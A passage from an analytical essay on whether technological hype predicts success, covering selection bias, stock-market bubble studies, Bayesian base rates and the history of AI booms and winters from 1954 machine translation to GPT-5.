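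The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% each time total capacity doubled. Capacity doubled about six times between 2009 and 2023, which by this rule should have cut prices by about 74% (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26), but they fell by more than 90%. Cheaper panels attracted more buyers, and the extra production made panels cheaper still. A forecaster who assumes slow growth will also expect prices to fall slowly, and that expectation then seems to justify the assumption.

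It is less clear that solar power has changed society. Its share of the world's electricity in 2024 was less than half of nuclear power's peak share. Nuclear power probably didn't meet the test for a transformative technology, and by that standard solar power hasn't qualified yet. Solar power is good evidence that experts can badly underestimate a technology's growth, but weaker evidence that they overlook transformations.

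### The wait for productivity

Even a technology that clearly works can take decades to have a measurable effect on the economy. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David explained why electricity took that long. In a typical nineteenth-century factory, one steam engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power from the shaft to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, which saved relatively little.

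The bigger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one without stopping the others. But this meant redesigning the factory, and few owners wanted to scrap a building that still made money. In 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they didn't provide half until about 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to the spread of motors.

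In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year between 1973 and 1995, then by nearly 3% a year until 2004. Economists attribute much of the improvement to making and using computers. The faster growth began eight years after Solow's remark and 44 years after the first American company delivered a commercial computer.

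Part of the explanation is that the technology sector was small. Krugman estimated in 1998 that information technology employed no more than 3% or 4% of American workers. If a sector makes up 4% of the economy and its productivity grows by 10% a year, it adds only 0.4 percentage points to national growth. A larger effect has to come from other industries, which need time to reorganise.

The length of the delay depends on which two events are chosen, and the table mixes adoption with effects on productivity.

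| Technology | Start | Later milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | Bell's first working telephone, 1876 | Half of American homes have one, about 1946 | 70 years |
| Electric power in factories | First central power stations, 1882 | Faster growth in manufacturing productivity, 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers | First commercial delivery in the United States, 1951 | Faster growth in national productivity, about 1995 | 44 years |
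| Solar power | First practical silicon cell, 1954 | 7% of the world's electricity, 2024 | 70 years |
| Internet | First link on ARPANET, its predecessor, 1969 | Half of American adults online, about 2000 | 31 years |

Because of these delays, scoring undated promises after only 20 years counts too many slow-spreading technologies as failures. By that rule, the telephone would have failed in 1896, when the United States had fewer than one telephone for every hundred people, and factory electrification would have failed in 1902.

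Promoters can also use the history of electricity to excuse any disappointment. But in 1902 an observer could have counted the electric motors in factories and seen the number rising. Nobody can do that for a machine that doesn't exist yet, such as the molecular assembler.

### How often are dismissals wrong?

The telephone and the internet show that dismissals can be wrong. Finding out how often they are wrong would require a collection of sceptical predictions, both correct ones, such as doubts about jet packs, and premature ones, such as some about AI.

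Popular lists of bad predictions leave out the dismissals that proved right and often misreport the ones they include. strategy+business' *A brief history of tech skepticism* lists 14 dismissals and names a speaker or publication for each, but cites no source for the wording. Its version of Preece's remark differs in date and wording from his 1879 testimony. It also attributes a remark about home computers to Ken Olsen, the founder of a computer company, but Shapiro (2016), in *Kenneth Olsen Computer Quote*, could find no evidence of it from around the time he supposedly made it. Kevin Maney of *USA Today* checked about half a dozen famous quotations of this kind and found that only one was genuine, according to *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (2005).

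The strategy+business article uses its list to argue against writing off the metaverse, though Meta has since begun to retreat from it. Someone could have used the same list equally well to defend the Segway.

*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) is the nearest thing to a systematic count. It compared Americans' predictions from that period with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of change and predictions that things would stay the same did not differ significantly in accuracy, and experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

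Wise's result is evidence against a general rule that sceptics are safer to follow. But a prediction that things will stay the same isn't quite a dismissal of a heralded technology. Someone could have predicted in 1900 that people would still travel by train in 1940 without any opinion about aeroplanes. A later project by Bryce Space and Technology set out to check at least 400 long-term forecasts, mainly to compare methods, time frames and subjects. No published study seems to give the error rate for dismissals of heralded technologies.

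A made-up example shows why a technology's dismissal tells us so little about whether it will succeed. Suppose 10 of 100 heralded technologies transform society, and critics dismiss nine of those 10 and 81 of the other 90. Of the 90 technologies that critics dismissed, nine succeeded, which is 10%, the same rate as for the whole group. *Not even wrong* likewise points out that some important inventions looked like toys at first, but so did many that never became anything more.

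### Growing use and falling cost

A forecaster would do better to look for signs that were visible while the critics were still unconvinced, most obviously growing use. The United States had about 3,000 telephones in 1876 and about 48,000 in 1880. The number of computers connected to the internet roughly doubled in 1995, the year of Stoll's column. Solar capacity had grown about sixfold in the five years before the IEA's 2009 projection.

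Falling cost is a less consistent sign of success. Solar panels and computers became dramatically cheaper, but a telephone subscription in London still cost £20 in 1891. A lower price helps only if price was what kept people from buying. Virtual reality headsets, for example, also got much cheaper but did not catch on.

Growing use can also mislead forecasters. American nuclear capacity kept rising through the 1980s because utilities were finishing reactors they had ordered years before. They had almost stopped ordering new ones, so new orders were a better guide to the industry's future than the number of reactors in operation. For consumer products, repeated use is a better guide than first purchases. Americans bought millions of citizens' band (CB) radios in the mid-1970s as sets became cheaper, but the craze was largely over by the early 1980s.

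## How does the choice of cases bias the result?

A sample made up only of hyped technologies that fell short has a success rate of zero by definition, so it can't supply a base rate for AI or anything else. The rate would be zero whether 1% or 90% of all hyped technologies had transformed society, and collecting 400 disappointments instead of four wouldn't change it.

Choosing cases because of how they ended is a mistake called *selection on the outcome*. To avoid it, the researcher would have to choose cases by hype alone, for example by including every technology that met a fixed test of hype in 1995, whatever happened to it afterwards.

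### What a list of failures can show

Political scientists have long had the same problem. Those who want to understand revolutions tend to pick one or more revolutions and study them closely. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) took three highly regarded studies of this kind and tested their arguments on cases chosen without regard to outcome. All three conclusions changed. One argument was that poor countries grow faster when their governments repress trade unions. Its supporters had looked at fast-growing economies such as South Korea and Taiwan, whose governments kept unions weak. But many slow-growing countries had weak unions too, and the pattern largely disappeared when Geddes included them.

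Goldfarb and Kirsch explain the error with racehorses. If most winners of the American Triple Crown ate more oats and grains than vegetables, a trainer might conclude that oats make horses fast. But the horses that came last may have had the same diet. Someone who concludes that hype predicts failure because every famous technological flop had excited press coverage is making the same mistake, since the technologies that succeeded may have had excited coverage too.

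A list of failures is still useful, because even one can disprove the idea that hype guarantees success, and studying it closely can show what went wrong, as with the cost of nuclear reactors. An article from Harvard's Ash Center says that IBM promised too much for Watson, an AI system it sold for health care. That is a fair reason to check what AI companies claim. But the example doesn't show what share of heavily promoted AI products failed, because nobody would have used Watson as a warning if it had worked. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, notes that disputes about such bias are often disagreements over which cases are the right ones to compare.

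### Forgotten failures and forgotten hype

Cases can also be missing through no fault of the researcher. *Survivorship bias* is the error of seeing only the cases that lasted. Waldner and Smith point out in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* that a study of every country in the world involves no deliberate selection, yet it covers only the countries that still exist. If the factor under study also affected which countries survived, the absence of the others will distort the result.

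Similarly, a study of every technology on sale today would miss magnetic bubble memory, a storage chip that electronics companies in the 1970s expected to replace disk drives. Most of the companies dropped it within a few years. In 1970 General Motors agreed to pay $50 million for the right to build the Wankel rotary engine, but never sold a car with one. Few people remember either episode, and forgetting such failures makes hype look like a more reliable sign of success than it was.

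Memory can also distort the record in the opposite direction, because people stop thinking of a successful technology as hyped. Investors were very enthusiastic about radio in the 1920s. A share in the Radio Corporation of America, the leading American manufacturer and broadcaster, cost $43 in January 1926, $568 in September 1929 and $15 in 1932. According to Goldfarb and Kirsch, the price didn't return to its 1929 level until the 1960s, even counting dividends. Yet more than 80% of American homes had a radio by 1940, and radio rarely appears on lists of hyped technologies.

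The two effects can produce very different estimates of the success rate. Suppose, for illustration, that promoters hyped 100 technologies and 10 succeeded, a true rate of 10%. Fifty years later, people remember nine of the successes but only 18 of the 90 failures. A historian who works from memory will find a success rate of 9 in 27, or 33%. Now suppose that people remember only one of those nine successes as hyped. Someone who asks for examples of hyped technologies will hear of one success and 18 failures, a rate of about 5%.

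### Hindsight and the people who make the lists

Even a researcher who finds every case has to judge which technologies were hyped, and knowing the outcome affects that judgement. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who were told the outcome thought it had been more likely than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

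The same presumably happens with technologies. A 1996 prediction that people would buy most of their books online now seems perceptive, while one that they would meet their friends in virtual reality seems foolish, though the evidence for both was thin at the time. In INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018), the marketing scholar Alina Sorescu complains that research on stock market bubbles has relied on "hindsight analysis" of share prices and seldom on formal statistical tests.

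A researcher could avoid some of these judgements by using a list made at the time. But the people who make such lists have their own reasons for including a technology. Gartner's charts, for example, left out most of the important technologies of their period until people were already adopting them. Consultants write about what their clients might buy. Journalists prefer a good story, and Goldfarb and Kirsch note that it was easier to tell one about human flight than about Bakelite, the first synthetic plastic.

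The standard shipping container made it far cheaper to move goods between continents and helped to relocate much of the world's manufacturing, but few people outside the freight business were excited about it in 1956. A list of hyped technologies would probably leave it out. That omission is correct when the list is used to estimate how often hyped technologies succeed. It biases an estimate of how often technologies in general transform society, because the list lacks successes that attracted little hype.

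### Technologies whose outcome is still unknown

Some hyped technologies have neither succeeded nor clearly failed when the researcher counts them. The researcher can treat these *censored cases* in three simple ways. Suppose that of 100 hyped technologies, 20 have succeeded, 50 have failed and 30 are pending.

| Treatment of the 30 pending cases | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 20 of 100 | 20% |
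| Leave them out | 20 of 70 | 29% |
| Count them as successes | 50 of 100 | 50% |

Leaving out technologies whose outcomes are still pending is neutral only if successes and failures take about equally long to become clear. Imagine 100 technologies, half announced 30 years ago and half 15 years ago, with a true success rate of 30% in each half. If failures become clear after 10 years and successes after 25, the older half has 15 successes and 35 failures, while the newer half has 35 failures and 15 pending cases. Without the pending cases, the success rate is 15 out of 85, or 18%.

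If failures take longer to become clear than successes, the error goes the other way. Promoters can delay a verdict of failure for decades by asking for more time, as believers in molecular nanotechnology can. If successes took 10 years to become clear and failures took 25, the same 100 technologies would show 30 successes and 35 failures, a success rate of 46%.

In both versions, a researcher who counted only the older half would get the right answer of 30%. This is the reason for leaving recent announcements out of a reference class. Leaving them out makes the class smaller and limits it to technologies from a time when investment and the press worked differently. The waiting period also has to be long enough, and 20 years was too short for the telephone or factory electrification.

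Experts often give their verdicts too early. In February 2019, Goldfarb told Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble* that bitcoin was "another burst bubble". He also thought a bubble was forming in machine learning, and gave the example of self-driving cars, whose supporters had talked as if their arrival were inevitable. Bitcoin's price had indeed collapsed, to about $4,000, but in October 2025 it reached a peak of about $126,000. Waymo, whose chief executive had doubted that self-driving cars would ever work in all conditions, was selling more than 250,000 rides a week by the spring of 2025, though only in a few cities. Anyone who had classed both technologies as failures in 2019 would have to reconsider them.

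In *What Kind of Bubble is AI?*, Doctorow (2023) has no doubt that AI is a bubble. But he divides technology bubbles into those that leave something behind and those that leave nothing, and admits that it can be hard to tell which kind you are in until it bursts. By that account, whether AI would leave something behind was still an open question when he wrote.

### Two studies that start from important innovations

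At least two groups of researchers have systematically compared innovations with the excitement around them. Both groups measured excitement by share prices and started from innovations that people already considered important.

*Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (Sorescu, Sorescu and colleagues, 2018) examined 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. It tested the share prices of the companies behind each one for a bubble, defined as a rapid rise followed by a fall, and found bubbles in 73% of cases. Bubbles were larger when the innovation was more radical, when the public knew more about it at launch, and when other industries could build on it, as app makers did on the smartphone. An earlier version, *Two Centuries of Epochal Innovation and Stock Market Bubbles* (2014), covered only 16 "epochal" innovations.

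Sorescu and colleagues also found that the companies' shares beat the market between the start and the end of the bubble. They take this as a sign that the innovations added value despite the bubble. But part of the gain may come from how they chose the cases. A company behind a major innovation has usually had some success, and an investor in 1900 couldn't have known which inventions historians would later call major.

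Goldfarb and Kirsch wanted to know why some innovations produce bubbles and others don't, so they needed cases of both kinds. They drew their 58 cases, all innovations that appeared between 1850 and 1970, from research on "long waves", the theory that clusters of major innovations drive economic cycles lasting several decades. For each, they went through old newspapers, business histories and whatever share prices they could find. They counted a boom and bust as a bubble only if it came with a rush of inexperienced investors and a persuasive story about the technology's future.

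Goldfarb and Kirsch concluded that a bubble is more likely when four conditions hold: nobody yet knows who will profit from the technology or how, investors can buy shares in companies that depend on it, a simple story focuses their hopes, and many of them are novices. After fixing this framework, they tried it on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet, liquid crystal displays and keyhole surgery. A press release from their university, Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019), claims that the four conditions helped separate speculation from reasonable risk "in every instance". But their book discusses several technologies for which the theory predicted a bubble and none occurred.

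Holding back 30 cases was a good way to test a theory of bubbles, but it doesn't help with the argument from past hype. Both groups of cases show how often excitement accompanies an important innovation, whereas someone forecasting AI needs to know how often an exciting technology turns out to be important. These probabilities can be very different. For example, most professional basketball players are tall, but very few tall people play basketball professionally.

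The two samples aren't all successes, either. The 58 innovations include the hovercraft and the Wankel engine, which changed very little for most people. So the 73% is the chance of a bubble among innovations that experts considered major, and only a rough estimate of the chance among those that transformed society.

### Share prices as a measure of hype

A bubble in share prices is also only a proxy for hype, because a technology can cause excitement without one. In April 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland, Ohio, with 12 electric arc lamps, and the press covered it widely. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company privately and mostly held on to their shares, so speculators had little to trade. In London, investors in the same lighting system produced a bubble. British electrical companies registered £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months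 of 1882, and in May shares in the Anglo-American Brush company lost £600,000 of their value in three days. Goldfarb and Kirsch attribute the difference largely to the London Stock Exchange, which listed small companies and settled trades only once a fortnight, so people could buy shares they couldn't yet pay for.

Insulin saved the lives of diabetic children from 1922, and Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in it. The telephone is harder to classify. Ordinary investors could hardly buy telephone shares before 1881. The price of American Bell shares then rose from $145 to $296 in about 17 months and fell back to $150 by the summer of 1884, perhaps because of lawsuits over Bell's patents. Goldfarb and Kirsch leave open whether this was a bubble, so someone scoring it yes or no could defend either answer.

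Prices can also rise and fall without any hype. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2006) describes a mathematical model in which investors are perfectly rational. While only a few companies use a new technology, investors can spread the risk by holding other shares, and the chance that the technology will prove very productive makes those companies valuable. If it does well and starts to spread through the whole economy, investors can no longer avoid its risk. They then demand a higher return for bearing it, so prices fall even though the technology is succeeding. The rise and fall look like a bubble in hindsight, but nobody could have predicted them.

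During a real bubble, share prices are a less reliable guide than usual to which innovations matter. Researchers who studied more than a million American patents from 1962 to 2017 found that investors overreact to new inventions during bubbles, according to a summary by the University of Minnesota's Carlson School. Share prices then rise by much more than the inventions are worth.

A crash is an even worse measure of how a technology turns out, as the dot-com bust showed. Morck (2021), in *Kindleberger Cycles*, writes that the crash of 1929 ruined investors in electric power grids, but the grids remained. He cites estimates that corporate research earns the company that pays for it 10–15% a year and the economy as a whole well over 40%, because other people find uses for the results. But power grids and the internet both succeeded, so these two crashes don't show how often a burst bubble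 leaves anything useful behind.

### From the chance of hype to the chance of success

Bayes' rule is the standard way to get from the chance that a transformative technology was hyped to the chance that a hyped technology will be transformative. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 technologies, or 5%, transform society. If the 73% figure holds for hype in general, promoters hyped 73 of those 100. To apply the rule, we also need to know how many of the other 1,900 they hyped.

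| Share of the other 1,900 with hype (assumed) | Hyped and transformative | Hyped, not transformative | Chance of transformation given hype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73 | 190 | 28% |
| 20% | 73 | 380 | 16% |
| 73% | 73 | 1,387 | 5% |

Only the 73% comes from data. The 5% and the whole left-hand column are assumptions, since neither study included a sample of unimportant technologies.

If promoters hype only 10% of the technologies that fail, hype raises the chance of a transformation from 5% to 28%. Most hyped technologies would still fail, as a sceptic might say, but hype would also be evidence of importance, as an enthusiast might say. If promoters hype failures as often as successes, the chance stays at 5%. Hype lowers the chance only if it is more common among failures than successes, and even if promoters hyped 90% of failures, the chance would fall only to about 4%.

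The assumed numbers affect the result much more than any error in the measured one. If we treat the 51 innovations as a random sample, the true share with bubbles could plausibly be from 59% to 83%, which would change the 28% in the top row to between 24% and 30%. But if only 1% of technologies are transformative, the 28% drops to 7%. The results in the table overlap with the earlier estimate that 2% to 20% of technologies heralded as transformative succeed, but this isn't independent confirmation, because both rest on guesses.

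Goldfarb and Kirsch used digitised newspapers to read what people said about important innovations when they were new. A researcher could do the same for forgotten products by drawing a few hundred at random from old trade catalogues and searching the same newspapers for them.

The answer would depend on where the forgotten products came from, because a different source would change both assumed numbers. Suppose the researcher used a million patents instead of a trade catalogue, and that 100 of those inventions had transformed society, 73 of which were hyped. Newspapers cover hardly any patented inventions, so perhaps one in a thousand of the rest were hyped, or about 1,000. A hyped invention would then have a 7% chance of being transformative, almost 700 times the 0.01% chance for patented inventions in general. A forecaster would still do well to bet against any particular hyped invention.

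## What do AI's earlier booms and busts predict?

A forecaster who doubts that reactors and headsets have much in common with AI can look at AI's own past instead. Since the 1950s, promoters have announced several AI breakthroughs that then disappointed. Historians usually say that two of these booms ended in an *AI winter*, a period when funding and interest fell sharply. These cases resemble today's AI more closely than cryptocurrency does, but there are very few of them.

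### Machine translation

In January 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. American defence and intelligence agencies wanted to read Soviet science, so they paid for a decade of further work and later set up a committee to review it. The committee's report, ALPAC (1966), describes the goal as English text "ultimately indistinguishable from text written by an American scientist" and puts the government's spending at $20 million. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks $12–13 million is more accurate, because the committee's total included computer equipment and research abroad.

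The committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help. In one test, readers of unedited machine translations of physics papers were 21% slower and understood 29% less than readers of human translations. One program translated the term for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". Editors could correct such mistakes, but the Georgetown team's edited translations in 1962 took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary human ones.

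The 1954 demonstration had worked because its designers chose the sentences. In ordinary text, a program has to decide which meaning of a word the writer intended. Another program printed "onion/bow" in a list of plants because the Russian word means both. Choosing between them requires knowing that bows don't grow from seed. Victor Yngve, who led the project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called this a "semantic barrier" and thought machines would have to understand what they were translating.

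Hutchins writes that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, though some projects had lost theirs before it appeared and one at the University of Texas lasted until 1975. The committee was right that practical machine translation wasn't close. But researchers revived the field with new methods in the 1980s, as Hutchins recounts in *Machine Translation*. By 2016, more than 500 million people were using Google Translate.

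### The first attempts at general intelligence

The founders of AI hoped for much more than translation. In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. DARPA, the American defence research agency, gave large grants, and early programs proved theorems in logic and solved algebra problems.

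Many of these programs searched through possible sequences of steps, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a program has ten options at each step, a five-step problem has 100,000 possible sequences and a 20-step problem has 10²⁰. A computer that checked a million sequences a second would need about three million years for the longer problem. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time. Toosi, Saboury and colleagues write in *A Brief History of AI* (2022) that researchers had commonly assumed bigger problems needed only faster hardware and more memory.

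In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for the British government and judged its prospects poor. The government then stopped supporting AI research in all but two universities, and DARPA cut its own AI funding around the same time.

Neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following written rules, had already lost favour. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes a 1958 *New York Times* report that the US Navy expected an early network, the perceptron, to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron with a single layer couldn't compute even a rule as simple as "one or the other, but not both". Funding for neural networks almost vanished, although the proof didn't apply to networks with more layers, which power today's AI.

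### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

In the early 1980s companies began to make money from narrower programs called *expert systems*, which applied rules that programmers had collected by interviewing specialists. One of them, R1, worked out which parts a customer's computer order needed. A textbook quoted by Muehlhauser (2016) estimates that by 1986 R1 was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. In 1981 Japan announced a ten-year "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers, and Toosi and colleagues put the investment at more than $1.3 billion.

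Expert systems failed in situations their rules didn't cover. Mitchell explains that specialists rely on common sense without noticing it, so nobody had written it into the rules. A program for diagnosing skin diseases might diagnose a rusty car with measles. The Fifth Generation project had similar trouble and ended in 1992 without producing the intelligent computers it had promised. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the term "artificial intelligence" out of her job applications.

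Some researchers had expected the bust. At a panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, Drew McDermott warned that excessive expectations could lead to an "AI Winter", which is how the term entered the field. R1 worked as its makers had said it would, but investors lost money because they expected the same success from hundreds of other systems in less well-defined areas of work.

### Software agents and the Semantic Web

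Most histories of AI leave out the next boom, in the 1990s, when companies invested in *software agents*, programs meant to search, negotiate and buy things for their users. *Semantic Web And Software Agents* (Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, 2025) quotes a 1996 article warning that organisations that ignored agents "may be committing commercial hara-kiri". Three years later, the article's author conceded that expectations had been too high.

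In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, and two colleagues proposed a "Semantic Web" for software agents. Website owners would label their pages in a form programs could interpret, so that an agent could find a clinic, check its opening hours and book an appointment. Governments, especially in Europe, funded a great deal of research. But owners had to do the labelling and agree on common terms, and they gained little until many others had done the same. Meanwhile, search engines got better at handling unlabelled pages. The agents didn't materialize, though some of the technology survives in search results and company databases.

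Pitkäranta and Hyvönen collected 16 charts of AI's history and put them on a common scale from "summer" to "winter". The charts generally show 1995 to 2010 as a winter, and none includes software agents or the Semantic Web as a boom. Anyone who counts AI's failures from standard histories will therefore miss at least one. They will also miss a recovery, because developers now sell agents that use language models to do much of what people promised in 1996.

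### Watson and self-driving cars

IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM soon promoted it as an adviser to doctors. Mitchell quotes an IBM executive's claim that Watson could "read all of the health-care texts in the world in seconds". The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson project and shelved it without using it to treat patients. IBM spent roughly $4 billion buying health-data companies and sold most of the business in 2022, reportedly for about $1 billion.

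Cancer doctors have to interpret incomplete records and choose between treatments when the evidence is thin, whereas a quiz question has one correct answer that somebody has usually written down. IBM trained its cancer advice software partly on cases invented by doctors at a single New York hospital, so its recommendations tended to reflect those doctors' preferences.

Forecasts for self-driving cars had firmer deadlines. *Business Insider* predicted in 2016 that there would be 10 million of them by 2020, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million within a year. Neither forecast came true. General Motors put more than $10 billion into its subsidiary Cruise, then gave up on its driverless taxis in December 2024, a year after one hit a pedestrian and dragged her along the road.

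Ordinary traffic was the easier part of self-driving. A car also has to cope with a fallen power line, or a police officer waving it through a red light. American drivers cover roughly 80 million miles for every death on the roads, so a self-driving car can't match their safety unless it handles very rare events.

Driverless taxis do now operate commercially. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, opened a small service near Phoenix in October 2020. By February 2026 it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, and the Chinese company Baidu runs a similar service. Waymo's fleet was still only about 2,500 cars in late 2025, compared with the 10 million that *Business Insider* expected. As of late 2026, the technology works in some cities, but it arrived years late and hasn't reached most people.

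### Were past experts always too optimistic?

Sceptics often say that human-level AI has been twenty years away for seventy years. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this on 95 dated predictions. About a third of the predictions they attributed to experts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts and non-experts made almost identical predictions.

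That last result was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how people reached a prediction, not whether they were experts. Kurzweil, among others, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those from researchers working on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The tendency to predict AI in about twenty years is therefore real, but much stronger among people who have chosen to work on general AI.

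The earliest forecasts were unusually hopeful. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on AI forecasting, noted that all six predictions from before 1980 in an edited version of the same data gave a time shorter than the median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of doing so, the probability that all six would is 1 in 64. But all six were public statements, which optimists have more reason to make. In 1972 Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the median answer of 50 years was longer than in almost every later survey.

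Muehlhauser read many of the famous predictions in context and concluded that people exaggerate the hype of the period. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, can seem confident or cautious depending on which quotation is chosen. Mitchell quotes him in 1961 confidently expecting something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser quotes him from a panel in the same year, saying that tasks such as language translation might need a different type of computer from any that then existed.

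Muehlhauser dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the 1980s boom was mostly about narrow commercial programs. So a few prominent founders were overoptimistic, but not every expert was, and the founders' colleagues became more careful within about twenty years.

More recent forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Levermore (2023) compared progress with experts' 2016 forecasts and judged that AI had advanced faster than they expected in writing text and code, but more slowly in playing games and in robotics. Armstrong's *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, which examines five well-known cases, criticises experts for general overconfidence. Overconfidence is different from optimism, because a forecaster can be too sure of a late date as well as an early one.

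### Mitchell's four fallacies

In mid-2021 Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, blamed the repeated disappointments on four mistaken assumptions.

The first mistaken assumption is that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", and his brother compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. The 1954 translation demonstration fits this description well.

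People also assume that what is easy for them will be easy for a machine. Walking down a crowded pavement feels easier than playing chess because evolution has had so long to perfect walking, while chess is new to us. This helps explain why a computer beat the world chess champion decades before one could drive a taxi.

The third fallacy she describes is assuming that a program said to "read", "learn" or "understand" can do everything a human reader or learner can. One of her examples is IBM's description of Watson. The last is the idea that intelligence happens entirely in the brain, so that a computer could have it without a body.

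Mitchell's account explains past mistakes better than it predicts new ones. She named self-driving cars, housekeeping robots and conversational companions as technologies that had proved much harder than many people expected. Five years later, companies sell driverless rides, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, but robots still can't do most housework. The slow progress of robots fits her second fallacy, the assumption that tasks easy for people are easy for machines. Chatbots cast some doubt on whether her fourth, the assumption that intelligence doesn't depend on a body, is a fallacy, since they hold useful conversations without bodies, though she could reply that they still lack general intelligence.

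The first-step fallacy is difficult to apply in advance. In 1969 the perceptron looked like an example of it, yet today's systems descend from the perceptron. Dreyfus did better than most sceptics because he argued from details. Muehlhauser judges that Dreyfus's 1965 criticisms of the methods of the time were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. But being right about one method doesn't show that the next one will fail.

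### Slowdowns that people declared too early

In June 2020 *The Economist* published a set of articles on AI's limits. In the introduction, *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, Cross said that a full AI winter was unlikely but that "an autumnal breeze" was picking up. He thought self-driving cars might never arrive, and that language systems' shallow grasp of meaning would limit their usefulness. That same month OpenAI began offering outside developers access to GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which followed in November 2022. Cross was right, however, to doubt Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that hospitals should stop training radiologists, who are still in demand. He also doubted that AI would add $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030, which it is too early to judge.

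The magazine returned to the subject in August 2024 with *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, the article that estimated how rarely technologies climb out of the trough of disillusionment. It reported that few American firms used AI and that investors were losing confidence. *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal* (Goldman, 2024), published in *Fortune* the same month, said the fall would be painful but "not a bad thing". In September OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. The share of American firms using AI has since risen from about 5% to about 20%, though the Census Bureau now asks a broader question.

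The third round followed the release of GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Sam Altman had likened talking to it to consulting an expert with a doctorate, but many users found it only slightly better than what they had. The psychologist Gary Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and Cal Newport asked in the *New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better. Users were disappointed partly because they had already seen most of the improvement since GPT-4 in OpenAI's intermediate models. By the end of the year, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had all released models that beat GPT-5 on many standard tests.

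The next such verdict could still be right, as some earlier pessimists were. The ALPAC committee, Lighthill and McDermott all warned of trouble that did come, and waiting a few months for a better model wouldn't have helped anyone who ignored them. It is too early to judge the disappointment with GPT-6.2 in late 2026.

### How much can two winters tell us?

Toosi and colleagues count two AI winters, but the number depends on definitions. Muehlhauser found one historian who dates the first setback to 1966 and another who calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes". Chauvet's *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) instead describes a cycle in which early successes meet philosophical criticism and unexpected difficulties every 30 years, in 1958, 1988 and 2018. If this cycle implied that AI would stagnate soon after 2018, it was wrong.

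The *rule of succession*, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, is a way to forecast from a short record. If something happened in *s* of *n* similar cases, the rule gives a chance of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it will happen in the next one. This is the same as adding an imaginary success and failure to the record, so a forecaster never reaches 0% or 100% from a few cases.

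Toosi and colleagues count two earlier AI booms, both of which ended in winters. That count gives a chance of (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 75%, that the current boom will end in one too. Other reasonable counts give different probabilities.

| Earlier booms | Number | Ended in a winter | Chance for the current boom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early general AI and expert systems | 2 | 2 | 75% |
| The same two, plus machine translation | 3 | 3 | 80% |
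| The same two, plus the 2010s (Watson and self-driving cars) | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| All of these, plus software agents and the Semantic Web (no separate winter) | 5 | 3 | 57% |

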